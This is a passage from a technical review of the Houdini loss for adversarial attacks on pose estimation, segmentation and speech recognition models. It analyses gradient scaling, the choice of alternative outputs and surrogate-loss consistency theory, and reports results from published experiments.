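Cross-entropy has a milder form of this problem. With two outputs and a gap of 14, its gradient weight is still 8 × 10⁻⁷. But *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows that the computed gradient can be exactly zero when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1. The paper reports 100-step PGD attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with the scores divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient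 was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies rounding as well as underflow as a source of error, and derives a scaling factor to keep the errors small. On three image datasets, attacks with this factor were stronger than attacks with cross-entropy and several other common losses. Neither work tests the Houdini loss, but the same scaling applies to it. An attacker can set s to about the size of a typical gap on unperturbed inputs.

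The attacker also has to choose how to score an output. For a transcript, Cisse and colleagues use the sum over all its possible alignments with the audio, but they do not specify whether they take the logarithm. If the score is a probability, the gap cannot exceed 1 and the exponential factor stays above 0.6. But the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. An unrelated sentence has a probability of practically zero, so its term adds almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining term points in the same direction as the gradient of the connectionist temporal classification loss used to train the recogniser.

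With log-probabilities, both sentences influence the direction, but the gap can easily exceed 100, which makes the unscaled weight zero. Cisse and colleagues obtained clearly different results with the two losses, so they probably used log-probabilities and either rescaled them or left out the exponential factor.

### Where the task loss drops out

The gradient formula has a consequence that Cisse and colleagues do not mention. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not a result from their experiments. The bracket in the gradient is minus the gradient of the score gap, so

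∇ₓ Houdini loss = −c · ∇ₓ δg

For a single pair of outputs, c is one positive number. The gradient of the Houdini loss therefore points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of the plain score difference g(x, z) − g(x, y), and the task loss and the exponential factor only change its length. Taking the sign removes the length, as does dividing by it:

sign(−c · ∇ₓ δg) = sign(−∇ₓ δg)

If z stays the same and nothing underflows, PGD on the Houdini loss takes the same steps as PGD on the plain score difference, whether the word error rate of z is 1/3 or 1. In the pose attack, Cisse and colleagues used the normalised step with a length of 0.1. In the speech attack, they used the maximum norm, for which the standard step uses the sign of the gradient.

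The optimiser can make a small difference. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, treat the sign function as part of the optimiser and generally got the most consistent results with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. With Adam, a constant factor such as the task loss still nearly cancels, but the exponential factor changes during the attack, so it affects how much the latest gradient counts relative to earlier ones. With a plain gradient step, c sets the step length and can make the attack very slow.

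The weights do affect the direction if the attacker adds up several Houdini losses. Suppose a pose model has a gap of 0.5 at the left wrist and 3 at the right wrist, with the same task loss for each. The weights are 0.352 and 0.0044 times that task loss, so the left wrist counts about 80 times as much. If the left wrist moves to a wrong position and its gap falls to −3, its weight also drops to 0.0044 times the task loss, and other keypoints can have more influence on the attack. With a plain sum of score differences, the attack would keep lowering the left wrist's gap. But a keypoint with a gap of 6 gets almost no Houdini weight unless the attacker chooses a larger s.

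In this example the task loss still doesn't affect the direction, because every missed keypoint counts the same under PCKh. It affects the direction only when it differs between the terms. Suppose the attacker adds the losses for "open a door", with a gap of 2.0 and a word error rate of 1/3, and "open a door now", with a gap of 2.1 and a word error rate of 2/3. The weights are 0.018 and 0.029. The second transcript has the lower score but contributes more because its word error rate is higher.

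Multiplying a sum over pixels by one mIoU for the whole image would not change the pixels' relative weights, and this common factor cancels when the gradient is normalised. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the Houdini score for segmentation as a product of class probabilities over all pixels, which makes the whole label map a single output. If the score is taken in logarithms, the gap between y and z is the sum of the gaps at the individual pixels, and every pixel where y and z differ gets the same weight. The mIoU can then influence a normalised attack only through the choice of z.

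### Choosing the alternative output

The published definition of the Houdini loss takes the model's prediction as z. As with the orbit loss, the loss and its gradient are therefore exactly zero wherever the prediction is right. Rescaling cannot help because the two score gradients cancel, so the attacker needs another rule for choosing z.

The table compares several rules for a recording of "open the door". The correct transcript scores 3.0, "open a door" 1.0, "open a door now" 0.9 and "forty two" −40.

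| Rule | Alternative output | Score gap | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | open a door | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Best output with an error rate of at least 0.5 | open a door now | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Loss-augmented decoding, β = 4 | open a door now | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Loss-augmented decoding, β = 1 | open the door (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed wrong output | forty two | 43 | 1.00 |

**Runner-up.** Cisse and colleagues suggest using the second-highest-scoring output, which is easy to find in classification and usually scores close to the correct one. In structured prediction it can be too similar to the correct output. If the score of a label map is a sum over pixels, the second-best map differs from the best only at the pixel where the top two labels' scores are closest. In the earlier image of 100 pixels, that mistake lowers mIoU by only about 0.05. Once the pixel has flipped, the prediction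 is wrong and can serve as z, but the gradient still involves only that pixel's scores. Dense adversary generation, an attack on segmentation that Wiyatno and colleagues review, avoids this by assigning a wrong label to every pixel and adding up the score differences over the pixels that are still correct.

The runner-up can also mislead an attacker in ordinary classification. Gowal and colleagues give an example with three classes and an input that can move only left or right. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but not enough to overtake the correct class within the budget. Moving left lets class 2 overtake it. The random starting point determines which way an attack on the current runner-up moves, so two random starts succeed only 75% of the time. Their alternative, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack on the plain score difference for each wrong class and always succeeds in this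 example.

They prove that this holds for any linear model if the set of allowed inputs is convex and there is at least one run per wrong class. Each score difference is linear in such a model, so gradient ascent on it cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, as it can when the attack follows the largest of several score differences. Across a million random linear classifiers with three classes, the runner-up attack with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be attacked successfully, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable.

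For deep networks there is no such guarantee, and Gowal and colleagues can construct cases in which either attack does better. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of a well-known robust CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, the best result on its public leaderboard at the time. On the corresponding MNIST model it reduced accuracy to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned ordinary PGD attack was slightly stronger, reducing it to 88.21%. A structured predictor has far too many wrong outputs to run the attack once for each. Gowal and colleagues also allow targeting only a shortlist of the highest-scoring classes, and an attacker on a structured predictor could similarly try a few alternatives that differ from one another in more than a pixel or a letter.

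In their untargeted speech attacks, Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" as the wrong output for every recording. This needs no search, and the output is wrong unless the speaker says "forty two". If the correct transcript has n words, with n at least 2, and contains neither "forty" nor "two", turning one sentence into the other takes exactly n edits, so the word error rate is 100%. The task loss in the formula is therefore 1 for nearly all sentences. The attack lowers the correct transcript's score relative to an arbitrary sentence, and the word error rate does almost nothing to guide it toward more harmful mistakes.

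**Best output beyond an error threshold.** For pose estimation, Cisse and colleagues choose the highest-scoring position more than αh from the true one, where h is the head size. This rule closely fits PCKh, which counts positions within that distance as correct. If h is 60 pixels and α = 0.5, the runner-up on the heat map is probably right next to the true wrist and would still count as correct. The threshold excludes everything within 30 pixels, so the attack targets the most plausible position that counts as a mistake, such as the other wrist. The search takes little compute because the program scans only one heat map per keypoint. For word error rate or mIoU, the corresponding search covers whole sentences or label maps and is much harder.

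**Loss-augmented decoding** maximises g(x, z) + βℓ(z, y), so the task loss influences the choice of z and still has an effect after the sign step. In the table, it picks an output that scores 0.1 lower but has twice the word error rate. If β is too small, as with β = 1 here, the search still returns the correct transcript and the gradient is zero again. *Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction* (2018) describes the same effect in training, where the search finds no violating output once every wrong output scores below the correct one by at least its own task loss. An attacker can avoid this by raising β (here, above 3.15) or excluding y from the search.

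Cisse and colleagues object to methods based on loss-augmented decoding because the search takes a lot of computation and the results are very sensitive to settings such as β. For non-decomposable losses, an attacker can avoid the exact search by having an ordinary decoder list its 50 best outputs, computing the exact task loss of each, and taking the one with the highest g + βℓ. This works with any task loss, but it fails if all 50 outputs are nearly identical.

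An attacker may want to fix only part of the output. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) studies attacks that force chosen words into an image's caption and leave the rest open. It treats the unspecified words as latent variables in a structured learning problem. One of its two methods uses latent structural support vector machines, the framework behind the structured hinge loss. The alternative output can be any caption that contains the chosen words, so the attack has to find the other words as well as the perturbation.

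## Checking what a surrogate guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it, given unlimited data, also minimises the task loss. Researchers justify the probit, ramp and orbit losses with consistency theorems, and Cisse and colleagues rely on consistency to argue that the Houdini loss suits attacks. But these theorems concern training, and an attacker needs a different guarantee.

### Two meanings of consistency

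*Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin, 2018) describes the more common notion, Fisher consistency, as the property that exactly minimising the expected surrogate leads to exactly minimising the expected task loss. The minimisation is over all functions from inputs to scores, so one can set the scores for each input separately and check the property one input at a time.

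Suppose a voice-controlled device can output only three sentences, and a recording is so unclear that the speaker said "open the door" with probability 0.4, "shut that gate" with probability 0.3 and "shut this gate" with probability 0.3. The transcript "open the door" has an expected word error rate of 0.6, because it differs from both other sentences in all three words. The expected rate for "shut that gate" is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5, and "shut this gate" has the same rate, so either of the less probable sentences is a better answer. A model trained with the log loss learns the probabilities, but the decoder returns the most probable sentence, "open the door", so the log loss is inconsistent with the word error rate.

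Blondel (2019) notes in *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* that the structured perceptron, hinge and log losses are generally inconsistent if the decoder returns the highest-scoring output. Blondel's losses are consistent when used with a different decoder that accounts for the task loss. In the example, such a decoder would compute the expected error rates and return one of the two sentences about the gate.

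McAllester and Keshet use a stronger notion of consistency for linear models. In a linear model, one weight vector w determines the scores for every input, so the scores can't be set independently for each input. Let L* be the lowest expected task loss that linear predictors with the given features can reach or approach. A surrogate is consistent in the strong sense if the expected task loss of the predictor trained on it approaches L* as the training data grow, whatever the features and data distribution. L* may be high if the features are poor.

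### Why the probit loss is consistent and convex losses are not

McAllester and Keshet's training rule picks the weights ŵₙ that minimise

average probit loss on n examples + (λₙ/2n) · ‖w‖²

where λₙ grows without bound, but slowly enough that λₙ ln n / n goes to zero. The proof that this rule is consistent has five steps.

1. A PAC-Bayesian bound, which controls the average loss of randomly perturbed predictors, holds for all w at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

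   expected probit loss ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2λₙ)) · [training average + λₙ(½‖w‖² + ln(1/δ))/n]

The term ½‖w‖² measures how far Gaussian noise centred at w is from Gaussian noise centred at zero. The trained weights minimise the right-hand side, so replacing them with αw*, where w* is any fixed vector of length 1 and α is any positive number, can't lower its value. For a fixed vector, the training average differs from the expected loss by at most about √(ln n / n). As n grows, the factor in front goes to 1 and the extra terms vanish, so the limit of the trained weights' probit loss is no higher than the probit loss of αw*. As α grows, noise of unit size matters less and less, and the probit loss of αw* approaches a value no higher than the task loss of w*. Since w* could be any direction, the limit of the trained weights' probit loss is at most L*. The probit loss is an average of the task losses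 of linear predictors, so it can't be below L*, and this limit is therefore exactly L*.

The theorem applies to the predictor that adds fresh noise to its weights before every prediction. McAllester and Keshet warn that the noise matters for models with hidden structure, such as the alignment between a sentence and its translation. For such a model, the probit loss can approach L* along a sequence of weight vectors while the task loss without noise stays above L* by a fixed amount.

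They also prove that the ramp loss is consistent, by bounding the probit loss in terms of it. The error term in the probit bound is proportional to ‖w‖²/n, while the error term in the ramp bound is roughly proportional to the cube root of ‖w‖²/n. If ‖w‖²/n is 0.001, the error terms are 0.001 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that training with the ramp loss needs more data.

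No convex loss is consistent in the strong sense, and one feature is enough to show why. Suppose there are two labels and the margin is m = w · v, where v is 0.01 for 90% of the examples and −1 for the other 10%. Any positive w classifies the 90% correctly, so the lowest possible error is 10%. Now take any convex loss h(m) that slopes downwards at zero, as the log and hinge losses do. Its expected value is

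F(w) = 0.9 · h(0.01w) + 0.1 · h(−w)

and its slope at w = 0 is 0.009h′(0) − 0.1h′(0) = −0.091h′(0), which is positive. A convex function that rises at zero keeps rising to the right, so every minimum lies at a negative w, where the model misclassifies 90% of the examples. With the hinge loss, the minimum is at w = −1.

The probit loss does not have this problem. Noise reverses the sign of w with probability Φ(−w), regardless of the size of v, so the expected probit loss is 0.9Φ(−w) + 0.1Φ(w). This falls towards 0.1 as w grows.

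The log loss is nevertheless Fisher consistent for ordinary two-label classification. A model that could score each input separately would score the unusual 10% without affecting the other 90%. The linear model uses the same w for both groups, so the unusual 10% can change the scores of the rest.

### The orbit loss needs a margin

Karmon and Keshet prove a similar theorem for the orbit loss by comparing it with the probit loss. They split the probit loss into two cases, according to whether noise of size σ changes the prediction ŷ. If the prediction stays the same, ŷ must still outscore the correct output y. The orbit loss contains the probability that ŷ outscores y under this noise, so this case contributes at most the orbit loss.

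In the other case, the noise changes the prediction. To make this rare, Karmon and Keshet assume that ŷ beats every other output by at least η, measured in units of the feature difference, where

η ≥ σ · √(2 ln(n/σ))

They conclude that the probit loss is at most the orbit loss plus σ. The rest of the argument follows the proof for the probit loss, with σ = 1/ln n, and shows that the probit loss of the rescaled weights (ln n) · ŵₙ approaches L*.

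The proof of the consistency theorem uses a bound that depends on the margin assumption, although the theorem doesn't restate it. η must be at least 0.52 with 10,000 training examples and at least 0.42 with a million. The training rule doesn't ensure such a margin. It seems hard to achieve in speech recognition, where many transcripts differ from the best one by a single short word.

The proof also appears to have a gap. It treats the noise along the direction between the old and new predictions as a single normal random variable, although the new prediction depends on the noise. McAllester and Keshet handle this in their proof for the ramp loss by summing the probabilities over all possible outputs. The same correction would replace n in the formula with the number of outputs. For a label map of 100 pixels with two possible labels each, and 10,000 training examples, the required margin would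 rise from 0.52 to 1.30. The theory behind the orbit loss is therefore weaker than the theory behind the probit and ramp losses.

### How closely one has to minimise

In practice, training stops before the surrogate loss reaches its minimum. In *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) study how much this affects the task loss. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the minimum. Their calibration function H(ε) is the smallest excess surrogate loss that a model can have when its excess task loss is at least ε. If H is convex, bringing the excess surrogate loss within H(ε) guarantees that the excess task loss is within ε. A consistent surrogate has H(ε) > 0 for every positive ε.

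They compute H for a quadratic surrogate, which penalises the squared difference between each output's score and minus its task loss:

(1/2k) · Σ over all outputs c of [g(x, c) + ℓ(c, y)]²

where k is the number of outputs. The best score for an output is then minus its expected task loss. For the unclear recording, the three scores would be −0.6, −0.5 and −0.5, so an ordinary decoder returns one of the two best sentences. This surrogate is consistent for any task loss, provided that the model can represent these scores.

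But the required accuracy varies enormously. The table uses a target of ε = 0.1 and a label map of T = 100 pixels with two possible labels each, so k is about 10³⁰.

| Task loss | Restriction on the scores | H(ε) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any mistake | None | ε²/4k | 2 × 10⁻³³ |
| Share of wrong pixels | None | at most ε²/2k | at most 4 × 10⁻³³ |
| Share of wrong pixels | Sum of separate pixel scores | ε²/8T | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |

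No optimiser can reach an accuracy of 10⁻³³, so the guarantee in the first two rows has no practical value. The accuracy required in the third row is feasible because the task loss distinguishes small mistakes from large ones and the scores have a matching structure. Osokin and colleagues did not compute exact values for the word error rate or intersection-over-union.

An inconsistent surrogate can be the better choice. Osokin and colleagues give an example in which the calibration function H is zero up to some error level, so training may never get below that level, but above it H is exponentially larger than for a consistent surrogate. Struminsky and colleagues extended the theory with a lower bound on H that remains useful for inconsistent surrogates.

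More recent work compares a trained model with the best model in a given class. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, use bounds of the form

excess task loss + task gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + surrogate gap)

Here the excess is relative to the best model in the class. The gap is how much further the expected loss could fall if a different model could be chosen for each input. The function Γ determines how well progress on the surrogate carries over to the task. According to Mohri and Zhong, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced structured losses with such guarantees in 2023, but with a square root for Γ. Ignoring constants, if the surrogate side is 0.0001, the square root only guarantees that the task side is at most 0.01, while a linear bound guarantees at most 0.0001.

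The square root comes from the curvature of ordinary smooth losses at a margin of zero. Mohri and Zhong's linear-core losses are straight lines with slope −1 between margins of −1 and 1, and smooth curves outside that range. They are convex and differentiable everywhere. Mohri and Zhong prove a linear bound for them, including for structured outputs. The theorem assumes that the model class can produce any scores for a given input.

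Such convex losses can exist, even though no convex loss is consistent in the strong sense, because their bounds include the surrogate gap. In the one-feature example, the hinge loss has its minimum of 0.909 at w = −1. The excess surrogate loss is then zero, but the surrogate gap is 0.909, because separate scores for the two groups would reduce the loss to zero. For the task loss, the excess is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The linear bound becomes 0.9 ≤ 0.909, which is true even though the model is wrong on 90% of the examples. Mohri and Zhong correctly emphasise that their bounds remain valid when the class doesn't contain the best possible predictor, but a valid bound may guarantee very little when the gap is large.

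The bound also depends on the number of outputs, k, through the size of the loss. The structured linear-core loss sums over ordered pairs of outputs, so it has about k² terms. Osokin and colleagues recommend scaling surrogates to ordinary size before comparing them. Dividing this loss by k² would multiply the right-hand side of its bound by k².

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training minimises the loss on inputs that an attacker has changed. For a classifier, the task loss is 1 if any perturbation within the attacker's budget causes a mistake and 0 otherwise. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reviews the results for this setting. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in 2021 that convex surrogates are not calibrated for linear models in this setting, meaning that minimising the surrogate may not minimise the task loss, even at a single input.

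A single ambiguous input illustrates the problem. Suppose its two labels are equally likely, the model gives it the score f, and an attacker can reduce the margin by r. If f is above r or below −r, the attacker succeeds only when the label is the one that the model rejects, so the error is one half. But for a convex loss h,

½h(f − r) + ½h(−f − r) ≥ h(−r)

and f = 0 attains this minimum. At f = 0 the attacker succeeds whichever label is correct, so the error is 1. The convex loss favours an undecided model, which is the easiest kind to attack.

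Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2021 that calibration is necessary for consistency in this setting but, again, not sufficient. Zhong proves that, under mild assumptions, no useful bound of the kind above exists when the surrogate is a convex loss's largest value within the budget. The positive results include bounds for the ρ-margin loss, a capped loss with the same shape as the ramp loss. These results help a defender choose a loss to minimise, but they don't establish which loss an attacker should maximise.

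### What an attacker needs instead

Cisse and colleagues argue that an attacker who increases a consistent surrogate can expect to increase the task loss. But consistency is about parameters that minimise the surrogate's average over many inputs, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and maximises the surrogate on one input, which may be unlike anything in the data.

Calibration also gives the implication in the wrong direction for an attacker. A positive calibration function means that a high excess task loss always comes with a high excess surrogate loss. It follows that in training, a low excess surrogate loss implies a low excess task loss. An attacker needs the converse, that a high surrogate loss implies a high task loss.

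The ramp loss is a counterexample that is consistent in the strong sense. Suppose an attacker can produce two perturbed versions of a recording of "open the door", which have the scores below and much lower scores for all other transcripts.

| Version | "open the door" | "open a door" | "forty two" | Ramp loss | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

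An attack that maximises the ramp loss chooses version A, where the transcript is still correct, over version B, where the transcript contains an error. The ramp loss is high in version A because a very wrong sentence scores almost as high as the correct one.

The ramp loss misleads the attacker because it is an upper bound on the task loss, so it can be high even when the task loss is zero. An upper bound can help show that a model is robust, but only if it is proven to stay low for every perturbation within the budget. A gradient attack that fails to raise the bound does not prove this.

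A lower bound that is also tight would suffice for an attack. Write ℓ(x) for the task loss on input x, and suppose that within the budget the surrogate S never exceeds ℓ and is never more than τ below it. If x₁ maximises S and x₂ has the worst task loss, then

ℓ(x₁) ≥ S(x₁) ≥ S(x₂) ≥ ℓ(x₂) − τ

so maximising the surrogate comes within τ of the worst possible damage. The first inequality needs the lower bound and the last needs the tightness. A lower bound alone is not enough, since a surrogate that is always zero is also a lower bound. The argument also assumes that the attack finds the global maximum of S, which gradient methods can't guarantee.

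Cross-entropy fails this test. The mean cross-entropy over pixels, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the share of wrong pixels, because the model assigns the true class a probability of at most one half at each wrong pixel.

| State | True-class probabilities | Mean cross-entropy | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.01 and 0.90 | 2.36 | 1 |
| Push the wrong pixel further | 0.0001 and 0.90 | 4.66 | 1 |
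| Flip the correct pixel | 0.01 and 0.49 | 2.66 | 2 |

Lowering the first pixel's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to the mean cross-entropy but no error. Flipping the second pixel adds 0.3 and makes the whole image wrong. If the attacker can make only one of these changes, maximising the cross-entropy favours the first, even though it adds no errors.

Robey and colleagues make the matching argument for ordinary classification in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. With ten classes, one perturbation might reduce the correct class to a probability of 0.109 and leave each of the others at 0.099. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.22. Another perturbation might leave the correct class at 0.49 and raise one wrong class to 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.71.

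To fix this, they have the attacker and the defender optimise different functions. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, since an upper bound is appropriate for minimisation. The attacker maximises each wrong class's lead over the correct class, much as in Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted, and keeps the best result. Apart from ties, this lead is positive for some class exactly when the model makes a mistake, so its maximum determines whether an attack is possible. In structured prediction, a positive lead still means that the model scores a wrong output above the correct one, but mistakes vary in size.

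Unlike an untargeted attack, a targeted attack tries to make the distance between the prediction and a chosen output t small, so an upper bound on that distance is the right kind of guarantee. If the mean cross-entropy towards a target label map falls to 0.07, at most about 10% of the pixels can differ from the target. The default training loss is therefore easier to justify for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one.

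### Applying the test to Houdini

Cisse and colleagues also give an argument of the right form. They point out that the Houdini loss is a lower bound on the task loss, since it multiplies the task loss by a probability, and that it converges to the task loss as the prediction's score grows without bound. This is correct if the alternative output z is the prediction ŷ. As with the orbit loss, the probability is then at least one half, so

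½ℓ(ŷ, y) ≤ Houdini loss ≤ ℓ(ŷ, y)

By the same reasoning, an input that maximises the Houdini loss over the whole budget has at least half the worst possible task loss, but it may not have much more. If one perturbed input has a task loss of 1.0 but its prediction only ties with the correct output, its Houdini loss is 0.5. Another input with a task loss of 0.6, whose wrong prediction scores well above the correct output, has a Houdini loss of nearly 0.6, so maximising the Houdini loss selects the second input.

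The convergence argument doesn't remove this factor of two, because the attacker can change the input only within the budget, so the prediction's lead cannot grow without limit. Reducing the noise scale s tightens the bound but shrinks the gradient. With a lead of 1, the probability rises from 0.84 at s = 1 to almost exactly 1 at s = 0.2, but the derivative with respect to the score gap falls from 0.24 to 0.000007.

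A bigger problem is that the lower bound holds only for z = ŷ. That choice gives no gradient while the prediction is correct, so an attack has to start with a different z, for which the bound fails.

It fails at the starting point, where the task loss is zero but the Houdini loss is positive. It can also fail after the prediction has changed. Suppose "open a door" scores 4.0, "forty two" scores 3.5 and the correct transcript scores 3.0. With "forty two" as the alternative, the Houdini loss is Φ(0.5) × 1 = 0.69, while the word error rate of the prediction, "open a door", is 0.33. The attack can bring the Houdini loss close to 1 by widening the lead of "forty two" over the correct transcript, but the word error rate stays at 0.33 as long as "open a door" scores higher than both.

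A probability above one half means that z outscores y, so an exact decoder cannot return y. For a transcript of n words, the word error rate is then at least 1/n, but a higher rate isn't guaranteed, however large the task loss of z. In pose estimation, the measured error can still be zero. The other wrist may outscore the true position while a point five pixels from the true position outscores both, and that prediction still counts as correct under PCKh.

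To guarantee a task loss of at least c, z must outscore every output whose task loss is below c. For "open the door" and c = 2/3, those outputs are the correct sentence and every sentence one edit away, or about 70,000 sentences with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Decoding the perturbed input and computing the task loss of the result takes much less computation. This measures the damage the attack has done, but not how much more was possible within the budget.

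## What the Houdini experiments measured

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues tested the Houdini loss on pose estimation, segmentation and speech recognition, comparing it each time with the loss used to train the model under attack. For images, they let the perturbation grow until the model's accuracy fell to a set level, then recorded the perturbation's size. For speech, they fixed the maximum perturbation size and recorded the error rate.

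The Houdini experiments measured the size of an image perturbation mainly by the root-mean-square change per pixel, which the paper calls perceptibility. The paper also reports the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and follows human judgements of similarity fairly well.

### Pose estimation

The experiments used 3,000 validation images from the MPII dataset and an Hourglass network, then among the best models for single-person pose estimation. For each keypoint, the alternative output was the highest-scoring position that PCKh counts as wrong. The comparison attack used the squared error of the heat maps. In the table, which comes from the preprint by Cisse and colleagues, "end" means convergence or 300 iterations.

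| Attack | Loss | Size at PCKh 50% | Size at end | SSIM at PCKh 50% | SSIM at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Squared error | 0.0048 | 0.0093 | 0.9986 | 0.9954 |
| Untargeted | Houdini | 0.0037 | 0.0048 | 0.9990 | 0.9987 |
| Targeted | Squared error | 0.0050 | 0.0089 | 0.9984 | 0.9959 |
| Targeted | Houdini | 0.0049 | 0.0079 | 0.9982 | 0.9965 |

In the untargeted attack, Houdini's perturbation was 23% smaller than the squared-error attack's at a PCKh of 50% and 48% smaller at the end. The 23% figure is the fairer comparison because it measures both perturbations at the same PCKh. The 48% is harder to interpret because the two attacks probably ran for different numbers of steps, and every step had the same length, so a longer attack can accumulate a larger perturbation. Cisse and colleagues report in the conference version that after 100 iterations Houdini had lowered PCKh from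 89.4% to 0.57%, while squared error had lowered it only to 24.12%. The squared-error attack did not match Houdini's result within 300 iterations.

The likely reason is that PCKh depends only on where each heat map peaks. An attacker can increase the squared error by distorting the map anywhere, even if the peak stays where it is. The Houdini attack instead raises the score of one specific competing position relative to the correct one.

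Cisse and colleagues note that the wrong poses generally still looked plausible, even when PCKh fell to near zero. In one photograph, 55 iterations reduced it from 81.25% to 0. Typical mistakes were slightly misplaced joints, swapped left and right limbs, and joints taken from several people. This fits the attack's method, which chooses the most plausible wrong position.

The targeted attack used pairs of images, and its goal was to make the network predict each person's pose on the other person's image. Houdini's advantage over squared error almost disappeared at 50%, where its SSIM was slightly worse, and was 11% at the end. Squared error is a reasonable loss for this purpose, because a heat map that closely matches the target map also has its peak in the right place.

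The published examples of these transfers took 435 to 1,000 iterations and placed 87.5% to 100% of the keypoints correctly. Their captions list perturbation sizes of 0.016 to 0.211, far above the averages in the table, and SSIM values above 0.98. A root-mean-square change of 0.211 on a scale from 0 to 1 would normally lower SSIM much more, so the captions may contain misprints or use a different scale.

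### Segmentation

For segmentation, Cisse and colleagues attacked a pre-trained Dilation10 network on validation images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes. They compared Houdini with the negative log-likelihood, the per-pixel cross-entropy used in training. They do not specify which wrong label map they used as the alternative output in the untargeted attack.

| Attack | Loss | Size at half the original mIoU | Size at end | SSIM at half the original mIoU | SSIM at end |
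|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 0.0037 | 0.0117 | 0.9989 | 0.9950 |
| Untargeted | Houdini | 0.0026 | 0.0095 | 0.9995 | 0.9959 |
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 0.0074 | 0.0389 | 0.9972 | 0.9935 |
| Targeted | Houdini | 0.0054 | 0.0392 | 0.9975 | 0.9937 |

In the untargeted attack, Houdini halved the mIoU with a perturbation about 30% smaller. In the targeted attack, the reduction in perturbation size was similar at the halfway point, but there was none at the end. The table omits the final mIoU, so the two attacks may have ended at different levels of success. In one demonstration, the network labelled a street scene with the outline of a minion, a cartoon character.

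In the reviews published with the conference paper by Cisse and colleagues, both reviewers doubted that the image results favoured Houdini by much. One read the pose and segmentation tables as showing that the two losses "perform similarly". The other found Houdini clearly better for speech but saw no "huge difference" on images. They have a point on SSIM, because every value is above 0.993 and the perturbations are hard to see with either loss. The root-mean-square sizes show a clearer advantage, but the tables give no error bars or repeated runs.

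A 30% smaller perturbation could still matter to someone who tests a model under a tight limit on perturbation size. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on Cityscapes in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked a dilated residual network with 100 steps and a maximum change of 4 per pixel value, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. PGD reduced the mIoU from 48.58% to 10.15%, PGD with momentum to 9.90%, and the Houdini attack to 5.04%. Doubling the PGD steps from 50 to 100 had lowered the mIoU by only 0.34 points, so a longer PGD run would probably not have closed the gap. Houdini's lead was smaller on a multitask model trained on adversarial images, where the mIoU was 21.96% under PGD and 19.45% under Houdini.

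The result from Mao and colleagues is the best independent evidence for the Houdini attack, and it suggests that the reviewers underestimated the difference on images. But Mao and colleagues wanted to compare models, not losses. They don't specify the alternative output or how they scored a whole label map, so we can't use their result to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the target.

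Xiao, Deng and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of Houdini for *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018). They used it to make two kinds of segmentation network produce chosen outputs, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or a street without cars. This confirms that targeted Houdini attacks work when another group implements them. Xiao and colleagues used the attacks to test a detector and did not compare Houdini with the training loss. Their adversarial images barely transferred between models, even between two copies of the same architecture with different starting weights.

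Later work on segmentation often mentions Houdini without running it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes it as related work, and *FSPGD* (2025) uses four newer or simpler attacks as its segmentation-specific baselines instead of Houdini.

### Speech recognition

The largest reported gains are in speech recognition. The attacked model resembled DeepSpeech 2, with two convolutional layers, seven bidirectional recurrent layers and one fully connected layer. It took spectrograms as input and had no separate language model. Without an attack, it had a word error rate of 12% and a character error rate of 1.5% on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech.

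Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 recordings in the clean test set. One attack increased the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss of the correct transcript. The other used the Houdini loss with "Forty Two" as the alternative output for every recording.

| Budget ε | Word error rate, CTC | Word error rate, Houdini | Ratio | Character error rate, CTC | Character error rate, Houdini |
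|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.3 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 2.2 | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 1.7 | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 1.4 | 9.3% | 12% |

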